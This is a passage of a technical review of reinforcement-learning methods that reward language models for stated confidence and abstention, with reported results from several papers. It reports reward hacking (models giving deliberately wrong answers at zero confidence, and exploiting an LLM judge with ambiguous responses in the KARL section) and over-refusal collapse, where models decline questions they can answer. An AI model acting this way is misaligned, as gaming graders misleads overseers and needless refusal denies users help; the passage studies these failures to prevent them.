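The training also failed to carry over to other kinds of questions. On a sample from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the original model declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, although it also declined 1,047 answerable ones. It declined only 11 of the unanswerable questions after training on the easier TimeQA questions, and one after training on the harder ones. The imitation stage may have caused part of this change, but the researchers did not test the model on SQuAD between the two stages, so its effect is unknown.

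## Rewards for stated confidence: RLCR

A three-valued reward teaches a model whether its confidence is above or below a single threshold. The model then declines in the same words whether its chance of being right is 45% or 5%, so a user who would accept a 45% chance can't tell which case applies. Alternatively, the model can answer every question and state its probability of being right. The user, or a program acting for the user, then decides which answers to trust.

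Without training, models are poor at stating how confident they are. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations that called for doubt and compared three ways of expressing it. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number.

### Why the honest probability scores highest

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is

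R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 points and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 30% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses only 0.09.

Let p be the true chance that the answer is right. The average reward is

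p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is smallest when q = p, so reporting confidence honestly maximizes the average reward. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If p is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 60%, 0.27 for 90% and 0.20 for 100%.

An honest model averages p², which increases with p. The reward therefore also favors the answer most likely to be right.

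### Why correctness must stay in the reward

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model that states its true chance of being correct, p, averages −p × (1 − p), or −0.24 points when p is 60%. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0, the maximum, because the stated confidence is exactly right. Damani and colleagues continued training a model that already answered 63% of test questions correctly, using this reward alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers at zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

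Adding a reward for correctness solves this only if that reward is large enough compared with the penalty for poor calibration. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt under four designs.

| Chance of being right | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Brier alone | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
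| 80% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Deliberately wrong, stated at 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logarithmic score, which is log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper, but its penalties have no limit. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, whereas the Brier penalty is never more than 1. With the logarithmic score, an honest attempt has a higher average reward than a deliberate error only when the chance of being right is above about 65%. Increasing the correctness reward lowers this threshold but never removes it, because as p approaches zero, the average logarithmic penalty shrinks more slowly than p.

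A bounded score can cause the same problem if its weight is too large. Doubling the Brier term makes deliberate errors worthwhile whenever p is below 50%.

Damani and colleagues showed the problem in an artificial task in which a model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution after seeing up to five draws. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the RLCR model predicted 34% of draws correctly. On real questions, though, training with the logarithmic score lowered accuracy by only a few points.

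A later study, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, also found deliberate errors on real questions. It trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions, each with two of its supplied sources removed. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
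| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The model gave up the largest share of its correct answers on hard questions, as the formula predicts, and sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but lowered it only slightly on another. When the researchers cut the weight of the logarithmic score to about a fifth, deliberate errors increased the reward only when the chance of being right was below 1.3%, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

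### Accuracy and calibration after training

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, then its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. They trained one version on 15,000 mathematics problems and another on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it.

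The RLCR paper compares its method with two others. In the first, a model is trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and then asked for its confidence. In the second, a separate 7-billion-parameter model is trained to read that model's responses and predict which are correct.

The table uses two measures of confidence. For calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The ranking score is the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. "Other tests" covers subjects the model was not trained on.

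| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests | Ranking, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | | | |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
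| **Mathematics** | | | | | | |
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| The same, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on the subjects used in training and greatly reduced calibration error. The model trained with a right-or-wrong reward gave a confidence above 90% for almost every answer, so its stated confidence did not indicate which answers were right.

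The comparison with classifiers is closer. On mathematics, the classifier matched RLCR's calibration and was better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. RLCR did better on unfamiliar subjects, but after mathematics training this advantage was small and came with slightly lower accuracy. RLCR also needs only one model.

RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was very low, but a model with 62% accuracy that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of about zero. That model's average Brier score would be 0.24, and RLCR's was 0.21 (lower is better). RLCR's confidence therefore contained a modest amount of useful information about individual questions.

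Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 but shortened the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

The results also held for two other models, OLMo-2-7B and, less strongly, Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, replacing the right-or-wrong reward with RLCR lowered calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

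A variant that first imitated 500 examples with better analyses was the best calibrated after mathematics training, but its accuracy on other tests fell to 43.8%. The researchers found that it often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### Training only the confidence: Rewarding Doubt

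Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to stop the reward from affecting the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer first, then treated that answer as fixed and trained only the confidence it stated afterwards, a whole number from 0 to 10. The model could no longer raise its reward by answering badly, so the logarithmic score was safe to use. They also kept the confidence used in the formula slightly away from 0% and 100%, where the penalty could be infinite.

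On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this method cut Llama-3-8B's calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its ranking score from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%, as intended. The method can't improve answers, so it suits a model that has already learned its task.

Rewarding Doubt was again compared mainly with a classifier, a small one that read the model's internal activity. The classifier had a lower calibration error on TriviaQA for all five models tested, but Rewarding Doubt had the better ranking score for four of them. On medical questions, which neither had trained on, Rewarding Doubt's calibration error was 0.11 and the classifier's was 0.21. As with RLCR, training the model itself helped most on unfamiliar subjects. But on questions about everyday common sense, Rewarding Doubt's error of 0.29 was no better than the untrained model's 0.28.

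Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach with the Brier score, training only the analysis and confidence of a model that had already learned to answer. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and its ranking score was only 0.53. They suggest that learning to answer and to state confidence together may help, or that the earlier training had made the model a poor starting point.

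*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives a different reason for separation. It finds that updates that improve accuracy and updates that improve calibration can change the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Its method therefore rewards the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. RLCR's small loss of accuracy suggests that the conflict was mild in Damani and colleagues' experiments.

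### One model for every level of risk

RLCR's reward is closely related to the error penalties used to teach abstention. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, imagine users who each want an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t, a threshold that varies by user. For each user, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the answer's probability of being correct is t. The model states its confidence once, and a program shows the answer only to users whose t is no higher than the stated confidence.

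Suppose the model's stated confidence is 70% and users' levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Then 70% of users see the answer, and the other 30% get an abstention worth 0.7 points on average. If the answer is correct, the average reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. If it is wrong, the average is −0.7 + 0.21 = −0.49. RLCR's formula gives the same rewards, 1 − 0.3² and −0.7², so it trains a model for all these users at once.

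Having a program make the decision avoided the problem in the researchers' first attempt, in which the model ignored the value of t stated in the prompt. RLCR needs this outside rule, which He and colleagues consider a disadvantage, but the rule also lets a developer change the threshold without retraining. Che and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for repairing models that have learned to refuse everything.

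Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Correctness + Brier | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, confidence from PPO's second network | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 |
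| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

The small model was better than GPT-5 at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, though GPT-5 solved far more problems. The fourth row, for PPO's second network, is perhaps more surprising. This network learns to predict the reward, so when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, its prediction estimates the chance of success. Developers who use PPO therefore get a good confidence measure on familiar problems without changing the reward, if they keep that network after training.

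Users may also want to know which part of a long answer is doubtful. Wu and colleagues had the model divide its solution into steps and state its confidence in each. The program highlights doubtful steps instead of deleting them, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Only the final answer had a label, so the researchers combined the confidences into one number and applied the same reward to that number.

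Taking the minimum of the steps' confidences works better than multiplying them. Multiplying ten confidences of 80% gives 11%, which may be about right for the whole solution even though each step's confidence is too high. With the minimum, the total can be 11% only if the model gives at least one step a confidence that low. When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, the ranking score was 0.79 for the minimum, 0.74 for the product and 0.62 for the original model.

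Neither this method nor RLCR settles what a model should say when a question has no answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* leaves open whether the model should answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with nearly 0% confidence. RLCR's reward favors a guess with any chance of matching the reference answer over an abstention marked wrong, even if the guess is almost worthless to the user.

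### Do models use confidence when they decide whether to answer?

Stating confidence and acting on it could be separate abilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with no special confidence training rely on an internal sense of confidence when they abstain.

They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o first had to pick one, and the researchers measured its confidence from the probability it gave that option, adjusted to match its accuracy on separate questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than the questions' difficulty or topic did. It was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%.

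This was only a correlation, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They compared its internal activity on 25 questions where it strongly favored its answer over declining and 25 where it favored its answer only weakly. Adding the difference to the model's activity on new questions reduced abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it increased abstention to 66.5%. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

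The intervention clearly changed behavior, but it may not have changed confidence alone. The researchers chose the questions by how strongly the model preferred answering to declining, so the difference may partly represent a general inclination to decline. Their measure of shifted confidence also includes the probability of the decline option, which is very close to the behavior the measure is meant to explain.

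In a final experiment, the prompt stated the confidence above which the model should answer. All four models tested abstained according to both this threshold and their own confidence, although Gemma needed a reworded prompt. GPT-4o was much too cautious. When told to answer above 46% confidence, it still declined half the time when its confidence was 80%.

The researchers also asked each model to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings predicted whether an answer was correct less well than the probabilities did, but they helped predict abstention even after accounting for the probabilities. The two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. A reward that improves a model's stated confidence may therefore not improve its decisions about when to decline, so developers who want both improvements should test for each separately.

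### Unfamiliar questions

RLCR's calibration is weakest on questions unlike those in training, where it would be most useful because users have little other evidence of reliability. Its calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other tests. With an error that large, a user who accepts only answers marked 80% or higher cannot count on 80% of them being right. Damani and colleagues also sampled several responses to the same question and found that, on unfamiliar subjects, the model's confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

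SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, is particularly hard. Wu and colleagues' mathematics-trained model answered only 5.8% of its questions correctly. Its calibration error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training and similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. But an error of 0.46 at that accuracy suggests that the model's stated confidence averaged about 50%. The confidence estimates from PPO's second network, which were accurate on mathematics, had an error of 0.67 on SimpleQA. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state a confidence both before and after reasoning, likewise improves calibration on two unfamiliar tests but treats SimpleQA as a more extreme case.

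Stated confidence values can also be too uniform to be very useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that even after training with confidence rewards, models often favor a few high values. When models were taught by imitation to vary their confidence before reinforcement learning, the values were more spread out and average confidence was closer to accuracy.

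### What people do with a stated probability

A well-calibrated number helps only if the user takes it into account. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that calibration is not enough to judge the risk of overreliance, which depends on how people act on what a model tells them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews research showing that people overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, and that longer explanations make them more confident in an answer even when it is no more likely to be right. RLCR's written analysis could raise users' confidence in the same way, although it is meant to express doubt.

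Replacing percentages with words would introduce another problem, because people disagree widely about what probability a word like "unlikely" means. A program that withholds answers below a confidence threshold doesn't require users to interpret the confidence level, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

Damani, Bani-Harouni, Wu and their colleagues all measured stated confidence against answer keys, so their results do not show whether people make better decisions when they see it. Later training on human comparisons of responses could also weaken the calibration, since raters tend to prefer confident wording.

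## When a three-valued reward makes a model refuse everything

A model that earns more for "I don't know" than for an error can learn to abstain on every question. *KARL*, from April 2026, describes this happening under the usual three-valued reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on questions from NaturalQuestions, which it answered from memory without writing out any reasoning. In the first steps, abstentions rose steeply and correct answers fell. With 64 questions in each training batch, the model soon abstained on everything. Every response in a group then earned 0, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

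The model that refused every question scored higher on the three-valued reward than the untrained model. Refusing everything averages 0 points per question, while the untrained model averaged −0.17 because it answered 38.7% of test questions correctly and 55.3% wrongly. Refusing everything was an easy policy for training to reach, but it was far from the best one. Trained with a right-or-wrong reward instead, the same model learned to answer 56.3% correctly and 43.7% wrongly, which would have earned 0.13 points per question under the three-valued reward.

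### Groups that can only teach abstention

In a group with only errors and abstentions, every abstention scores above the group's mean, as in TruthRL. The table gives the advantages for groups of eight.

| Group | Advantage of each abstention | Advantage of each error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 7 errors | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 abstentions, 4 errors | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 abstentions, 1 error | +0.38 | −2.65 |

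The advantages are the same for any abstention reward higher than the reward for an error.

These groups are useful when the model will never know the answer, but they also arise when it would have found the answer on another try. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, eight answers will all be wrong 43% of the time. Such groups are especially common early in training, before the model has learned to recall more of what it knows, and *KARL* calls the result an "abstention trap".

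This explains the push to abstain on questions the model keeps failing, but not why the model would also stop answering questions it usually gets right. In August 2026, Che and colleagues published an analysis of how the push to abstain spreads and why the model then has trouble recovering.

### Answering as a gate

They treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability

a = 1 / (1 + e^−v)

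where v is a number that training adjusts. Let m be the average reward for answering, which is q − λ(1 − q) for a question the model gets right with probability q. Ordinary policy-gradient training with a KL penalty then changes the gate by

change in v ∝ a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the gate's value before training and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second is the KL penalty's pull back towards the original model.

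The factor a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers, multiplies both the reward term and the KL term. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.0099 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The reward term shrinks because a model that rarely answers is rarely rewarded for answering. The KL penalty's pull also weakens, which is more surprising because developers rely on it to pull harder the further a model drifts. The distance v − v₀ grows only logarithmically as a falls, while a(1 − a) shrinks roughly in proportion to a.

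The KL penalty is also too small to prevent the model from refusing everything. If the original model answered 88% of questions and refused the other 12%, the penalty for refusing everything is β × log(1 / 0.12), or 2.12β. At β = 0.001, a common setting, that is 0.002 points per question.

### Three conditions for collapse

Che and colleagues prove that the gate closes in this way when three conditions hold together, and that removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the kind of model they analyze.

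For a model to learn to refuse everything, answering everything must lose points on average. Suppose the penalty λ for a wrong answer is 4.5, so the break-even confidence is 82%. A question the model gets right 95% of the time earns 0.73 points on average, and one it gets right 25% of the time loses 3.13. If four in five questions are the harder kind, answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question. Negative average scores are common on difficult material. All but three of the models in the first AA-Omniscience results had negative net scores.

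The questions must also share a gate. If each had its own, training would close the gates for the hard questions and leave the others open, so the model would end up very close to the break-even rule. In the model that Che and colleagues analyze, v is a shared constant plus a multiple of a bounded confidence signal. Training on the hard questions lowers this constant for every question. For the model to keep answering the easy ones, the weight on the confidence signal must be large enough to offset this, but that weight grows only logarithmically with training time.

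Finally, a model can learn to refuse everything only if abstaining is something it does during training. If it always answers and a program withholds the doubtful answers later, the reward can't teach it to refuse.

Under these conditions, the average loss per question shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. A developer would see the reward climb steadily from about −2 towards 0, much as it would if the model were learning to answer well. The model can eventually learn to tell easy questions from hard ones and start answering again, but this may take far longer than anyone trains.

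### One answer among eight

GRPO adds a further problem once answers become rare. Suppose a group of G responses contains one answer with reward r and G − 1 abstentions with reward 0. The mean is r/G, and the standard deviation is |r| × √(G − 1) / G. Subtracting the mean from r and dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer an advantage of

+√(G − 1) if it is correct, −√(G − 1) if it is wrong

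The advantage no longer depends on the size of the reward. With G = 8 and λ = 4.5, a wrong answer gives a mean reward of −0.56 and a standard deviation of 1.49, so its advantage is (−4.5 + 0.56) / 1.49, or −2.65. With λ = 1, the mean is −0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the advantage is again −2.65. A correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 in both cases.

The average advantage of answering is therefore 2.65 × (2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above 50%. At λ = 4.5, answering a question with a 70% chance of success loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should decline. But under GRPO, answering has an average advantage of +1.06. Raising λ in this range to make the model more careful would have no effect.

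The shift occurs only when the model answers a question much less often than once per group, which is 12.5% of the time for G = 8. Above that rate, GRPO pushes the answer rate in the direction that λ implies. On a question with a 70% chance of success, the pushes below and above that rate oppose each other and can hold the answer rate near 1/G, so that the group size determines how often the model answers.

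Che and colleagues checked these predictions by training a four-parameter gate on answers they had already collected and graded. When answers were rare, changing λ among 1, 4 and 9 did not change the direction or speed of training. The answer rate at which λ stopped having an effect fell by a factor of 3.79 when G rose from 64 to 256, close to the predicted 4.

Some training programs discard uniform groups and sample new questions to replace them. This avoids wasted updates, but Che and colleagues prove that the model moves towards abstaining by the same amount per response generated, with or without this step. When the model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so most of the computing time would go into finding the remaining groups.

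### Silencing questions the model can answer

For their main experiments, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with λ = 4.5. They built the training set to meet the first condition. Before training, the model's accuracy was between 15% and 35% on each question in one group, which made up 80% of the set, and at least 90% on each of the rest. The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read off the exact probability that it would answer. They used a variant of policy gradient that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion cannot have caused the results.

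The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The same thing happened in all three runs, each with a different random seed.

In a second set of runs, the researchers ignored the rewards on the hard questions but kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty on those questions. The median for the easy questions stayed at 100% throughout, which shows that the rewards on the hard questions had pushed the models toward refusing. By the end, the reward gradient in the collapsed models was exactly zero and the KL penalty's gradient was below one billionth, while the reward gradient in one of the comparison runs was still 108.

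The larger Qwen2.5-7B was more cautious from the start. Given the option to abstain, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its gate still closed by step 10 and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then reopened sometime between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median returned to 100%, but the mean reached only 65%, so many easy questions remained unanswered. This single run shows that a model can recover, but it is little evidence of when to expect recovery.

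The proof extends from a simple gate to whole responses only if separate parameters control the content of answers and the content of refusals. Ordinary transformers use the same parameters for both, so the proof does not cover them. The experiments show that collapse can happen anyway, but they cover only one model family, a training mixture chosen to cause the problem, and models forced to decide in the first token whether to answer or refuse. Che and colleagues did not test models that can refuse in their own words or after some reasoning.

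### Why TruthRL kept answering

TruthRL used the same three rewards, Llama model, batch size, learning rate and KL weight as the run that collapsed in *KARL*, but its model still answered 76% of CRAG questions when it had retrieved documents. Che and colleagues suggest that answering probably didn't lose points on average, because the documents made the questions easier. The difference can't be explained by their other reason, that λ was 1 and so GRPO's shift to a 50% threshold changed nothing, because λ was also 1 in the run that collapsed.

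The results from both papers fit the second reason fairly well. The table shows each model before training and how often it abstained after training with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The last row for each model comes from the main comparison in *KARL*, not the run that collapsed.

| Model and test | Correct before | Wrong before | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CRAG with documents | 48.8% | 43.5% | 24.0% |
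| Llama, CRAG from memory | 40.1% | 44.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama, NaturalQuestions from memory | 38.7% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen, CRAG with documents | 49.0% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen, CRAG from memory | 30.6% | 48.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen, NaturalQuestions from memory | 23.0% | 44.5% | 83.0% |

Each model abstained more where its original answers were worse. Some of this is appropriate, since a model that knows less should decline more. The two models that answered CRAG from memory began with more wrong answers than correct ones but did not come to refuse everything, so a negative average reward for answering is not enough to cause collapse.

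Wei and colleagues' models also reasoned step by step before deciding whether to answer, and could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the Llama model in *KARL* did no reasoning and could write at most 64. Reasoning may give a model a better signal of which questions it can answer, and Che and colleagues find that a gate escapes much sooner when its confidence signal has no upper limit. Nobody has tested this explanation by adding reasoning to a run that collapses.

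TruthRL itself came close to total silence with a crude checker, which may have created the first condition by rejecting correct answers.

### KARL: rewards that depend on the model's current knowledge

The KARL method uses each group of eight responses to estimate whether the model can answer the question at that point in training. If at least one response is correct, correct answers earn 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1.

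After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the new rewards give different advantages from 1, 0 and −1 only in groups that contain all three outcomes, so groups with only errors and abstentions are unaffected. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six errors, the abstention's advantage falls from +0.90 to −0.38. Used alone, the new reward left Llama with 36.0% correct answers and 50.0% abstentions on NaturalQuestions, close to the 34.9% and 53.6% it had with the fixed reward.

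Most of the benefit came from a preliminary stage, the first half of training, in which half of the questions had a plain right-or-wrong reward. Under that reward, a group of responses containing only errors and abstentions produces no update. The model could learn to answer better on those questions while the others preserved its ability to abstain. In the second half of training, every question used the new reward.

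| Training | Llama: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixed 1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL recovered many of the correct answers that the fixed reward had suppressed, but also led to more errors. It had a higher net score than the fixed reward in seven of the eight comparisons across these two models and four tests. The exception was NaturalQuestions, where Qwen gave 14 more correct answers per 100 questions with KARL but 19 more wrong ones.

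The method can make a model abstain too rarely or too often. When all the questions in the first stage had a right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Training only on questions that the original model usually got right had nearly the same effect, with 0.5% abstentions and 51% errors. With four responses per question instead of eight, the model abstained on 57% of the test questions, because four attempts often miss an answer that the model could find. If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, there is a 41% chance that four answers are all wrong, compared with 17% for eight.

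The researchers also found that when a language model judged whether each response was correct, wrong or an abstention, the model being trained learned to exploit the judge. It wrote ambiguous responses that could pass as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The researchers stopped this by first searching each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only those without one to the judge.

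### AWA-RL: a different abstention reward for each question

*To Answer or to Abstain*, from July 2026, trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent that looks up answers in Wikipedia. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. When abstaining also earned 0, the agent got 49.3% of questions right and declined 1.7%. When abstaining earned 0.05, it declined 99.9% and got none right.

When abstaining earns a reward of 0.05, answering is worthwhile above 5% confidence, so the best policy would still answer most questions. The model instead declined far more than its rewards warranted, as the 2019 graph agent did. GRPO's normalization helps explain this model's behavior. In a group of 16, the size used in this study, one abstention among 15 errors gets an advantage of +3.87, which strongly encourages abstaining, even though the abstention earned only 0.05 points more than each error.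 If one of the errors becomes a correct answer, the abstention's advantage is −0.06, which barely discourages abstaining.

In the paper's method, AWA-RL, the abstention reward for each question depends on p, an earlier version's success rate on it, with a minimum of 5%. The reward starts at

1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate, 0.13 at 50% and 0.02 at 90%. A lower γ makes abstaining less rewarding on every question.

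The reward for abstaining also falls when the agent abstains more than expected across a batch, reaching −1 if it abstains on everything. In groups made up of errors and abstentions, this can push the agent away from abstaining, because abstaining may now earn less than a wrong answer. For example, if the expected abstention rate is 30% and the reward for abstaining on a particular question starts at 0.3, that reward drops below 0 once about 46% of the batch's responses are abstentions. The researchers smooth the adjustment over several steps to limit the effect of random variation between batches.

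They tested each reward with and without first training the model to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. The table gives averages over three sets of questions that require combining several facts.

| Abstention reward | From scratch: correct | Wrong | Abstained | After imitation: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
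| Always 0.2 | 0% | 7.9% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Imitation alone prevented the collapse. Even with a constant abstention reward of 0.8, the agent that had imitated successful searches still answered 56% of the questions. This agent is right more often from the start, so fewer of its groups consist only of errors and abstentions. Added on top of imitation, AWA-RL raised the share of correct answers by about four points over the constant reward of 0.2, with nearly the same error rate. Without imitation, AWA-RL kept the agent usable when it would otherwise have stopped answering.

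The method requires running the earlier model on every training question, and developers still have to choose γ. The researchers also warn that an agent trained this way may decline more questions on subjects where models are already weak, such as minority cultures, and so give some users less help than others.

### Reversing the KL penalty

The usual KL penalty averages over the responses of the model in training, so once that model has stopped answering, answers hardly count in the average. Che and colleagues show that the reversed penalty, which averages over the original model's responses, keeps its pull on the gate. The original model still answers most questions, so the penalty grows without limit as the chance that the model in training answers approaches zero.

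However, the pull is still weak at ordinary settings. In the earlier example, where answering lost about 2.4 points on average, a reversed penalty with β = 0.001 would stop the fall at an answer rate of about 0.04%, or one question in 2,700. That leaves the model a little feedback to learn from, but it would answer too rarely to be useful. Che and colleagues derived this result without testing it on a language model. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied responses, does not help either, because its effect on the gate shrinks in the same way as the usual KL penalty's.

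They also simulated a penalty on changes to the gate's parameters. With this penalty, the simulated model answered nearly as many questions as the best policy would when its confidence signal was strong or moderate, but it still answered none when the signal was weak.

### Reporting confidence and abstaining later

The repair that Che and colleagues recommend is to remove the abstain option during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, and its reward is

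2 × y + 1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, a program withholds any answer whose confidence is below the break-even value, 82% in these experiments. The model gets feedback on every question, however low its confidence. If it reports 1% on a question it gets right 95% of the time, the reward still rises steeply as it reports more. A gate at 1% would barely move.

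Like RLCR's reward, the reward uses a Brier score for confidence, but it gives correctness twice the weight. The change matters most on hard questions. For a model that reports its confidence accurately, raising the chance of a correct answer from 2% to 3% adds 0.0105 points to the average reward, compared with 0.0005 under RLCR's weights.

On the same mixture of questions that had led Qwen2.5-1.5B to refuse everything, this training raised the share of easy questions answered from 47% to between 78% and 81% in three runs. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and confidence became somewhat better calibrated. In a single run, the 7B model answered 98% of the easy questions after training, with 94% accuracy.

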